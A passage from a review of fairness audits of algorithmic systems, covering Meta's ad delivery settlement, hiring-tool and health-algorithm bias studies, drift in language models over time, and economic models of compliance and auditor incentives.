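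Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it seemed to have much less effect there. The hair product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system and 43% to 44% Black when the ad was labelled as housing. When it was labelled as a job or credit ad, the audience was still 55% to 60% Black. One ad shown to three audiences is only modest evidence about job ads in general, but the result shows why an auditor should test a voluntary extension separately from the version a court requires.

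Imana and colleagues also found loopholes in the settlement's targets:

- The targets count impressions, not people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.
- The targets count every ad equally if it has enough impressions. Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving the largest 19% of ads unchanged. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions.

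There is no evidence that Meta has exploited either loophole, but the official reviews might not show it if Meta had. Meta pays the reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, which recalculates the results from Meta's summary data and runs no test ads. The settlement entitles Guidehouse to any information it needs to verify compliance with the targets, but this doesn't help it detect effects the targets leave out, such as higher costs.

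### What only internal records can show

Some problems don't appear in a system's answers. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

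Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one cost $10,000 to treat last year and the other $6,000 because she had trouble getting appointments. An auditor who submits both records will get a higher score for the first patient, which may predict cost accurately. Changing the patient's race would not reveal the problem either, because the algorithm did not use race. The researchers found it by comparing scores with medical records that showed how ill the patients were. A hiring tool that predicts managers' ratings could have a similar flaw if managers underrate some groups, and an auditor would need an independent measure of job performance to find it.

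*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by how they play online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The resulting impact ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule.

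The results for individual jobs were worse. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% had an impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant difference, even after a correction for testing many positions. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. Combining the results for different jobs can hide such problems. For example, a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have equal overall rates.

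An earlier study, which pymetrics funded, inspected seven of its models and found that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true, because a model that passes an adverse impact test on its training data may still produce unequal results among actual applicants.

The records also showed how the same person fared at different employers, which an audit of one employer could not have done. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce. With the company's help, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations. Some people rejected everywhere they applied might therefore have done better by applying more widely.

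Internal records have gaps too. About 60% of the applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues treated a missing recommendation as a rejection, which is reasonable for jobs with thousands of applicants, but they did not see employers' final decisions. They also did not measure whether success at the games predicts success at work.

### Evidence from users

Auditors can study a deployed system without the company's help through data donation, in which volunteers share what the system showed them, such as their social media feeds. Diakopoulos considers this stronger evidence than data from simulated accounts because it records real people's experience. But the volunteers may differ from other users, and the auditor can't change one characteristic at a time as in a correspondence test.

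In a crowd audit, many ordinary people help look for problems or judge which ones matter. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 act as people of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations. They found 506 situations where its choices differed significantly between groups. They then showed 500 Americans pairs of cases drawn from 306 of these situations and asked which one most deserved review.

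The participants prioritized high stakes and situations many people face, and paid less attention to the size of the gap. Their own stereotypes also affected their judgement. For example, the model portrayed women as more likely than men to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women seem too fearful, while another thought it was realistic. A crowd may therefore help an auditor decide where to look, but a bias can be harmful even if few people complain about it.

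### Barriers to outside testing

Outsiders can query a public chatbot or buy an ad, but they usually can't send test applications to an employer's scoring tool and see the scores. They can apply for the job under invented names, but they see only the employer's reply and can't tell whether the tool or a recruiter decided. Platforms also limit what their customers see. In 2021, LinkedIn did not break down an ad's audience by sex, and Meta's advertisers can't see how the Variance Reduction System changes their bids.

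Many sites' terms of service forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, which auditors often need. In 2020, a federal court in Washington ruled that researchers who planned to test job sites for discrimination with fictitious profiles would not commit a crime under the federal computer fraud law merely by breaking the sites' terms. Companies can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads through a browser extension that volunteers had installed, so platforms can obstruct even audits that rely on data donated by users.

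Researchers who work with a company avoid this problem but have to negotiate terms. Bommasani and colleagues' agreement with pymetrics protected the company's confidential information and ended their access in December 2025, but it did not allow the company to edit or veto the research.

The law sometimes gives researchers access without the company's agreement. Gaebler and colleagues used public records law, which generally doesn't cover private employers, and European law gives some researchers a right to data from large platforms. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal records. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a major provider of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The claimants' lawyers may see records that no outside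 researcher could obtain, though the court can keep them confidential.

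## Repeated tests and the expiry of audit results

An audit describes a system as it was when it was tested, but people rely on the result for much longer. New York City, for example, lets employers use a hiring tool for a year after one audit. To find out how well such results last, *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) ran the same bias test on language models at three points over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total.

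### One bias test on three dates

In the test, language models played a venture capitalist. Each request contained a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, along with the founder's name and university. The model had to decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder varied in every combination of:

- gender and origin, with three names for each pairing of two genders and six origins (36 names)
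- an elite or a less prestigious university
- a university in the United States (Harvard or Utah), Britain (Oxford or Sussex) or China (Tsinghua or the Harbin Institute of Technology)

That gives 36 × 2 × 3 = 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, so one run took 5,400 requests. In this factorial design, every name appears equally often with every university. The 2,700 answers about elite graduates therefore cover the same names as the 2,700 about other graduates, and all 5,400 answers also show the effects of gender and origin.

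On 14 September 2025, Facchini tested four models, one each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. On 14 September 2026, Facchini tested the only one of those models still available, the successors of all four, and a model from Anthropic. In October 2026, six models judged the original pitch again, along with five new pitches, including one for a physiotherapy app.

Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In October, this premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini attributes the pattern to the models' similar training data, which reflect investors' past preference for elite graduates.

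A degree is not a protected characteristic, and an investor might defend the preference on economic grounds. Facchini chose this preference because it was large and all the models shared it, which makes changes easier to see. The study is therefore better evidence about how long a measurement stays accurate than about discrimination.

### The same name a year later

The model still available in 2026 was gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The date in its name identifies a fixed version, and Facchini sent it identical prompts both times. The table shows some of the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much the amounts vary.

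| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The elite premium fell to about four fifths of its former size. In euros, it fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, while the average investment fell from about €121,000 to €116,000.

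A joint test of nine effects found a difference between the two Septembers that chance would produce about once in 200 times, but it can't show which of the nine changed. The drop in the elite premium is significant if all 5,400 answers are treated as independent, but not under a stricter test that allows for similarity between answers about the same name and corrects for testing nine effects. A further test ruled out a change of 0.2 or more in the elite premium, so an auditor who relied on the old figure would have been off by less than that.

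The October run suggests that the change over the year was real, because the elite premium hardly moved in those five weeks. Other models were less steady. The premium in Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, more than gpt-4.1's changed in a year. In gpt-5.6-sol, it rose from 0.27 in the first half of a single run to 0.42 in the second half, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Since Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, the normal variation between runs is unknown. Auditors should measure it before they certify a figure, or they may later mistake it for drift.

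### Version drift and product drift

Facchini uses "version drift" for cases where the model behind a name stays the same but behaves differently because the provider has changed something about how it runs, such as its safety filters, default settings or hardware. In "product drift", the name points to another model or stops working.

Version drift is a plausible explanation for the change in gpt-4.1's answers, since OpenAI says that changes to its infrastructure a few times a year can alter a model's output. But the cause remains unidentified. An outsider can't tell from the answers alone whether the provider changed the settings or secretly replaced the model, and Facchini's 2025 records include the code that requested the model but not the name of the model that answered.

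Product drift affected the other three models from 2025. Google and Mistral retired their models around the start of June 2026, and the hosting company Together AI withdrew DeepSeek's model from the service Facchini had used in May. A one-year audit certificate issued in September 2025 would have outlasted each model by more than three months.

The successor models still favored elite founders, but not always on the same measure. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among founders it funded, gave them €30,435 more. The new one funded them 33 percentage points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who repeated only the comparison of amounts among funded founders would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two thirds, even though elite founders' overall advantage had more than doubled.

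Facchini could test an old model and its successor on the same day only for OpenAI. The premium was €12,966 in the old model and €24,987 in the new one, but the difference was not significant after correction. For the other providers, the comparison cannot separate the effect of a new model from anything else that changed during the year.

### How much warning providers give

Facchini also examined the public documents of the five providers and Together AI to see how much notice they promise before retiring a generally available model.

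| Company | Minimum notice in its documents | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date only |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the public contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and the promised notice periods are on web pages that the companies can edit. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private.

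Providers sometimes replace a model without retiring its name. On 8 October 2026, Google began to answer requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. It announced the change in a changelog but not in the answers.

Facchini uses these results to build a general theory that a whole class of models shares a bias, though the evidence for it applies only to the model tested, on the date of the test. Facchini developed much of the theory after the first two rounds of data, so those rounds support it less than a successful prediction would. Facchini did predict the direction of the premium across the six pitches in advance.

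### Earlier and other evidence of drift

The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of opinion-survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. To measure normal variation, the researchers also ran the same version twice. GPT-3.5 changed only 2.8% or 7.0% of its survey answers between those runs, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

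AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the researchers had tested only primes. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the model's behaviour had changed but its ability might not have. The figures above come from a later version of the study, which used equal numbers of primes and composites. GPT-4 still did worse in June, when it called nearly every number composite and skipped the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for. The distinction between behaviour and ability matters less for an audit, because the employer's existing prompt gets the new behaviour whether or not the model's ability has changed.

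The 2023 study compared two versions with different dates in their names, but more recent work has found changes under a single name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface in August and October 2025. Negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones by about ten to one in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that a difference in testing caused the change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias halved in seven weeks under a fixed version name, while another matched its earlier value to three decimal places. The researchers found no notice from the provider. Neither 2026 study measured fairness between groups.

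The models behind general names change more often. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over 19 months. They also scored nine providers on how much each disclosed about such changes. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the company's published safety tests.

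### Detecting that a model has changed

Repeating a full bias test every day would be expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to detect that a model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) track the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its answer. Their method could detect a single step of extra training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but only some providers reveal these probabilities.

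Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the answers. They use prompts for which two answers are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each, with the model's randomness at its lowest setting, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
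2. Send each of the five 50 times to record the normal mix of answers.
3. At each later check, send each of the five three times and compare.

If two answers to a prompt are still equally likely, three requests will all return the same answer a quarter of the time. This would happen for all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000, so if it does, the model has probably changed.

The researchers monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year at the low prices of the models they monitored. In a separate survey of 131 services, they found suitable prompts for 78%.

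*API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a provider is secretly sending some requests to a different model. It stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 honest services in the trial, and could detect when 10% of requests were going to another model by using a few hundred queries, at a cost of cents. Substitution is harder to detect when the provider tries to hide it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise test prompts and answer them with the correct model, or mix the two models' answers at random.

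None of these methods shows whether a change affected fairness. A hardware update could break a tie without changing any hiring decisions. The methods are most useful as an inexpensive way for an auditor to tell when to repeat the bias test.

### Unfairness without a change to the model

A hiring tool can also fail an audit it once passed because the applicant pool has changed. Suppose it advances 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. If half of the men and half of the women are qualified, it advances 50% of each group. The employer then advertises somewhere new, and the qualified share of women applicants falls to 30%. The tool now advances 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% of women, and the impact ratio drops from 1 to 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold.

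The tool's error rates for women are the same as before, so it would still pass an audit that compared only error rates. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves in general that when outcome rates within groups change, some fairness measures stay the same for an unchanged model and others can change. An auditor who records only the impact ratio can't tell a change in applicants from a change in the tool.

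In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues followed this kind of drift for ten years. They trained three models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia, using American veterans' surgery records from 2013, and tested them on nearly 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023. All three models were more accurate for women than for men from the start, and the gap widened in each. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients.

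The researchers also tried updating the models whenever their overall predictions became less reliable. This reduced the accuracy gap between men and women in the readmission model almost to its original size, but did not close the racial gap in the pneumonia model. It also widened one gap between men and women in the pneumonia model that had been narrowing. That gap had narrowed because the original model's risk estimates became less reliable for men, bringing them closer to the less reliable estimates for women, so a shrinking gap can mean that the better-served group is doing worse. The updates widened the gap because they mostly helped men, who were 91% of the patients.

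A tool's decisions can change who applies. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) calls this a sampling feedback loop, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a group with low admission rates whose members stop applying. The impact ratio can stay the same when this happens. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8. If half of the women then stop applying and the tool advances 20 of the remaining 50, the ratio is still 0.8, but half as many women reach an interview.

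Decisions can also distort the records that auditors use. Suppose a hospital's tool correctly flags 100 patients in each of two groups who would fall ill without treatment. If treatment prevents the illness in 60 patients from one group and 20 from the other, the records will show 60 and 20 apparent false alarms, respectively. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that this effect can make a tool fail fairness criteria it met in training. The paper recommends predicting what would have happened without the intervention. Nobody can observe that directly, so the approach depends on assumptions about the missing outcomes.

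### When to test again, and who pays

The main remedies put the work and the cost on different parties.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Who pays | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Employer and auditor | Employer | Anything that changes between audits |
| New audit after a change | Model provider announces, employer re-audits | Mostly the employer | Unannounced changes and new kinds of applicants |
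| Version record in every answer | Model provider | Model provider | Whether fairness changed |
| Continuous monitoring | Employer or software firm | Employer or software firm | Small gaps and small groups, for a long time |

Yearly audits are easy to schedule and enforce, but every notice period Facchini found was shorter than a year. Facchini therefore recommends a new audit whenever a provider announces a retirement or redirects a name, or when a technical check shows a change. Employers would have to pay for audits at times the provider chooses, unless their contracts pass on the cost.

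A useful re-audit is harder than the first audit because both results contain sampling error. To detect a five-point change in a gap, an auditor with two separate samples needs about 3,100 cases per group each time, twice as many as it takes to detect a five-point gap. An auditor who keeps the original applications and answers can resubmit the applications and look only at the decisions that changed, which usually takes fewer cases. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) found that weighting the population differently altered the reported change in disparity, even when the records, predictions and model update stayed the same. The paper reports each group's rate alongside the gap, which would reveal whether a gap shrank because one group did worse.

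Abraham and Bucknall want rules that specify which changes to a system trigger new requirements. A large shift in a model's abilities would require a full new evaluation, while a measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. The provider would also have to log changes to components such as safety filters and standing instructions. None of these triggers measures fairness between groups, so a regulator of hiring tools would need to add one that does. Providers could tune their models to the fixed prompts, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some secret.

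Version records would show an employer which audit applies to which decision. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so an auditor can later confirm that the service is running an identical copy. The record would have to cover filters and settings as well as the model. In Facchini's test, Claude-fable-5-1's elite premium rose while the model name in every answer stayed the same. A customer would also have to trust the provider to fill in the record honestly.

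Of the four, only continuous monitoring can promptly detect changes in both the model and the applicants, and only if it uses the employer's real decisions and data on applicants' sex and race. Vadlamani and colleagues add that when monitoring finds a violation, the firm must correct a system already in use, usually without time to retrain the model. European law requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after release, but a software firm that builds its hiring tool on another company's language model can't control when that model changes.

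Outsiders could do some of the monitoring, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they sampled have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. They propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

Facchini also suggests auditing a class of models instead of one. Employers could learn from such an audit that the next model will probably favour elite graduates too, but it could not show that a particular tool meets the four-fifths rule, because the size of the bias varied so much between models. Employers could instead run a model with public weights on their own computers, so that it changes only when they choose. They would have to pay for the hardware and staff, and would still need to monitor who applies.

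## Economic models of compliance and auditing

A developer will keep paying to make its hiring tool fair, and to retest it after every change, only if it benefits from doing so. Economists have long studied similar choices by sellers of products whose quality buyers can't see, and by people subject to laws that the authorities can't enforce everywhere at once.

### Why buyers may not pay for fairness

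*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the classic model of used cars to explain how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. The quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands.

But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, and the average falls again. However low the price goes, the cars on offer are worth only three quarters of it to buyers, so no cars are sold.

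Unlike car owners, software developers choose the quality of what they sell. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge a product by the market average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. Suppose fairness costs a developer 100 per customer, and employers would pay 150 more for a tool they knew was fair. If 80% of the tools on the market are fair, an employer will pay up to 120 extra for any of them. A developer that stops working on fairness still gets the 120 and saves 100. As more developers do this, the premium shrinks, and when only half the tools are fair it is 75, which is less than fairness costs.

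This argument assumes that employers would pay for fairness if they could recognise it. That is doubtful in hiring, where most of the benefit goes to applicants. If a fair tool is worth only 60 extra to an employer, the employer won't cover the cost of 100 even with perfect information. A legal requirement might solve that problem.

### When certification works

If employers would pay more for fair tools, an auditor can help by certifying which tools are fair. Suppose a certified tool sells for 150 more, and the auditor certifies 95% of fair tools and 10% of unfair ones. A fair tool then earns an extra 142.50 on average, and an unfair one earns an extra 15. The difference is 127.50, so a developer profits from making its tool fair if doing so costs 100.

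If the auditor passes half of the unfair tools, an unfair tool earns an extra 75 on average and the difference falls to 67.50. Developers then do better by skipping the work and hoping to pass. Employers will also pay less for the certificate once they learn how unreliable it is. Akerlof makes a similar point about schools, which certify their students' abilities. If a school is unreliable, its able students suffer because employers can't trust its grades.

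The auditor's fee also affects which developers apply. With the stricter auditor, a fair developer has 42.50 left after paying for fairness, so it would not apply if the fee were higher than that. Unfair developers would not apply if the fee were above 15, because they would expect to lose money. A fee between 15 and 42.50 therefore attracts only fair developers.

Cheap and reliable certificates can put pressure on developers who don't apply. In a lecture quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*, the economist David Autor describes this as the reverse of the lemons problem: "the good products drive down the price of the bad ones". The fairest developers get certified first. Buyers then expect less of the remaining tools, so the next fairest get certified, and so on until only the worst remain uncertified. According to Autor, the outcome depends on whether sellers have a credible way to disclose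 quality and how much disclosure costs. Buyers must also know that an uncertified developer could have applied.

### The deterrence condition

A law can give developers a reason to comply even if buyers don't care. The standard analysis goes back to a 1968 paper by Gary Becker. As Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Becker treated breaking the law as a calculation that weighs the gain against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. For a developer that cares only about money, the condition for complying is:

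cost of compliance < expected penalty + expected loss of sales

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probability that a violation is found and punished. Suppose compliance costs 100 and the fine is 1,000. If auditors inspect 20% of developers and detect half of the violations among them, and the regulator punishes 80% of the violations reported to it, the probability of punishment is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8%. The expected penalty is then 80, so violating is cheaper than complying unless the developer also expects to lose more than 20 in sales.

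A regulator such as New York City's can weaken a law by bringing few cases, even if the law allows large fines. If the probability of punishment were 1%, the fine would have to exceed 10,000 to deter violations, and a small firm might be unable to pay that much. Developers lose sales only if customers learn about a violation and care about it, so keeping audits confidential removes some of the deterrent.

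### The inspection game

The calculation above treats the inspection rate as fixed. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it treats other people as part of nature. Unlike the weather, police respond to how people behave, and they have less reason to watch a road where nobody speeds. Tsebelis therefore models enforcement as a game in which each side responds to the other.

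Suppose again that compliance costs 100 and the fine is 1,000. An inspection costs the auditor 20 and has a 50% chance of detecting a violation. The auditor gets a reward of 200 for each violation it catches, and the regulator fines every violator caught. The table shows the average payoffs, ignoring lost sales. The developer's payoffs are measured relative to complying.

| | Auditor inspects | Auditor does not inspect |
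|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | Developer −400, auditor 80 | Developer 100, auditor 0 |
| Developer complies | Developer 0, auditor −20 | Developer 0, auditor 0 |

If developers always comply, auditors stop inspecting to save the 20. If auditors never inspect, developers violate, which makes inspection worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is for both sides to vary what they do, at rates that leave the other side with nothing to gain by changing:

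- **Inspection rate:** A violation saves the developer 100 and costs it 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 on average if the auditor inspects. The two balance when the auditor inspects 100/500 = 20% of the time.
- **Violation rate:** Inspecting a violator earns the auditor 0.5 × 200 = 100 on average, and every inspection costs 20. The two balance when the developer violates 20/100 = 20% of the time.

Doubling the fine to 2,000 doubles the average cost of being inspected to 1,000, so auditors need to inspect only 10% of the time to offset the developer's gain from violating. The violation rate stays at 20% because the fine doesn't appear in the auditor's calculation. Among 100 developers, 20 still violate, but auditors catch one on average instead of two. The higher fine saves the cost of ten inspections but doesn't make job applicants any better off.

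Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty may reduce violations at first, until the authorities notice and inspect less. Rewards for good behaviour have the same problem. A subsidy that halved the cost of compliance would also halve inspections and leave violations at 20%.

Violations fall when inspecting becomes more worthwhile for the auditor. Halving the cost of an inspection from 20 to 10 would halve the violation rate, so auditing methods that need fewer queries could improve compliance even if the law stayed the same. False alarms have the opposite effect. Agarwal and colleagues use a version of the game in which the auditor always recognises a violation but incurs a penalty for challenging someone who complied. With an inspection cost of 20 and a reward of 200, the violation rate is 10% without that penalty and 25% with a penalty of 40.

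The fine has no effect on violations here because the auditor's reward doesn't depend on it. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), by contrast, the inspector keeps the fine. If the auditor in the example received a fifth of each fine, doubling the fine would raise the reward to 400, and violations would fall to 10% along with inspections.

The result also depends on both sides settling at the equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates groups of citizens and inspectors who copy their more successful peers. In such groups, chance eventually eliminates either crime or obedience to the law. Crime was more likely to disappear when penalties were either high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and least likely to disappear when they were intermediate.

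When inspectors were extremely scarce, the penalty again stopped mattering. Crime came to dominate if it started below the rate that makes inspections worthwhile, because inspectors stopped inspecting before it became common. This extreme result depends on the assumption that people only copy others. Once every inspector has stopped, inspections cannot resume because there is no active inspector to copy, whereas a real regulator can decide to restart them.

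### Committing to an inspection rate

In the inspection game, auditors lose money by inspecting when every developer complies, so they have no financial reason to keep inspecting. A regulator can solve this problem if it can bind itself to a fixed inspection rate. At a rate of 21%, a violator expects to pay 105 in fines to save 100, so every developer complies. Compared with the original equilibrium, one extra inspection per 100 developers reduces violations from 20 to zero.

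Larger fines now improve compliance too. Suppose the regulator can afford to inspect only 15% of developers. Raising the fine from 1,000 to 2,000 increases the expected penalty from 75 to 150, and the developers switch from all violating to all complying. A regulator that already has full compliance could instead use the larger fine to cut its inspection rate from 21% to 11%.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves a general version of this result, building on earlier work by Maschler. An inspector who can commit to an inspection rate chooses the same rate as in the ordinary equilibrium, 20% in the example, and the other side complies. At exactly 20%, a developer does equally well by violating or complying, but the regulator could make compliance the better choice by inspecting slightly more often.

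The proof assumes that the inspector prefers compliance. An auditor who earns 200 for each catch would rather have some violators to find, so in the example the commitment has to come from the regulator or the law. The commitment also has to be believable, and von Stengel suggests using a random device with odds that outsiders can verify. A legal duty to audit every tool once a year is a simpler commitment.

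In von Stengel's full model, however, the inspector's commitment deters violations only while inspections remain. The inspector has a limited number to spread over a longer period, and the inspected party can count them, so it starts violating after the last one. A developer that knows its yearly audit has just finished is in a similar position, unless the regulator holds some inspections in reserve.

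Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* considers cases where enforcement can repair the harm from a violation. In these cases, a regulator may do better to wait and match its effort to the violations that occur than to commit to a level of effort in advance, depending on how strongly each side responds to the other. Waiting is less attractive in hiring, because a rejected applicant can rarely get the lost interview back.

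A long relationship between the regulator and the organisation may also help. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) models an organisation that can fall out of compliance despite its efforts, as a hiring tool can when its applicants or the underlying model change. The regulator does best by combining inspections at regular intervals with self-reporting. An organisation that admits a problem pays fines while the problem lasts, and inspections stop until it is back in compliance.

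### Paying auditors to look hard

The auditor in the inspection game earns a bounty for each violation it catches. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, warn that bounties can fail completely. They model a market in which AI companies race to release new systems and can move faster by skipping safety precautions. Each company must use a private auditor licensed by the government.

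An auditor can spend 1 on better tests, which detect 60% of unsafe companies, or spend nothing and detect none. Companies see what the auditor has done before they decide whether to take precautions. In the cases of most interest, they take precautions only if the auditor has invested. The government pays 1.2 under one of two schemes:

- **Bounty:** The auditor gets 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. If it invests, the companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1. If it doesn't invest, it also catches nobody but loses nothing. Auditors therefore don't invest, and companies remain unsafe.
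- **Vigilant payment:** The auditor gets 1.2 regardless, but has to return it if the government finds that it missed an unsafe company. If it invests, the companies behave safely and it keeps 0.2 after costs. If it doesn't invest, it ends up with nothing.

Bounties work better in the ordinary inspection game, where they hold violations to 20%, because developers can't see in advance whether the auditor will inspect. In Bova and colleagues' model, the auditor's effort is visible and deters the violators who would have earned it a bounty. A bounty also gives auditors a reason to exaggerate or invent violations when companies comply.

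Vigilant payments require the government to discover what auditors missed, and the model assumes that it always does. If it discovered only half of the missed cases, an auditor that didn't invest would keep half its payment on average, and the payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 to make investing worthwhile. If it discovered only a quarter, the payment would have to exceed 4. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs considerable monitoring capacity of its own, so private auditors can't replace it.

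In simulations by Bova and colleagues, some auditors didn't invest even with vigilant payments. When companies became safe regardless of the auditor, auditors grew complacent, and unsafe companies could return. Higher payments make auditors more diligent, but in this model they can also slow down companies that society would prefer to move fast. Bova and colleagues also expect companies to pay more to auditors who seem likely to judge them favourably. Researchers have studied this problem in field experiments on who pays the auditor.

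### Licences that only compliant developers would buy

Regulators can also shift the burden of proof to developers. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose a licensing system for this purpose:

1. The regulator sets an entry fee, for example 100, and a limit on what any licence allows a developer to earn, for example 1,000.
2. It offers a menu of licences. Each one specifies how much the developer may earn for every possible test result.
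3. The developer pays the fee and picks a licence, or stays out of the market.
4. The regulator tests the tool, and the result determines the developer's earnings.

The simplest licence allows earnings of 1,000 if the tool passes a test and nothing if it fails. If non-compliant tools have at most a 10% chance of passing, their developers expect to earn no more than the fee of 100 they paid, so they have no reason to enter. The developer of a compliant tool with a 60% chance of passing expects to earn 600. The licence can therefore deter non-compliant developers even with an imperfect test, as long as their tools' chance of passing is no higher than the fee divided by the earnings limit.

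Singh and colleagues prove that such a system can keep out every non-compliant developer and still attract every compliant one if and only if the set of failing evidence distributions is closed and convex. An evidence distribution gives the probability of each result the regulator might see when it tests a tool. The set is convex if any random mixture of two failing tools also fails, and closed if a tool exactly on the borderline counts as failing.

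The four-fifths rule doesn't meet this condition. Suppose tool A advances 60% of men and 40% of women, while tool B does the reverse. Each has an impact ratio of 0.67 and fails. A developer that sends each applicant to A or B at random will advance 50% of men and 50% of women, so the mixture passes with a ratio of 1.

No menu of licences can attract the mixture without also attracting A or B. Under any licence, the mixture's expected earnings are halfway between those of A and B. If neither A nor B is expected to earn more than the fee, the mixture isn't either, so it stays out even though it complies.

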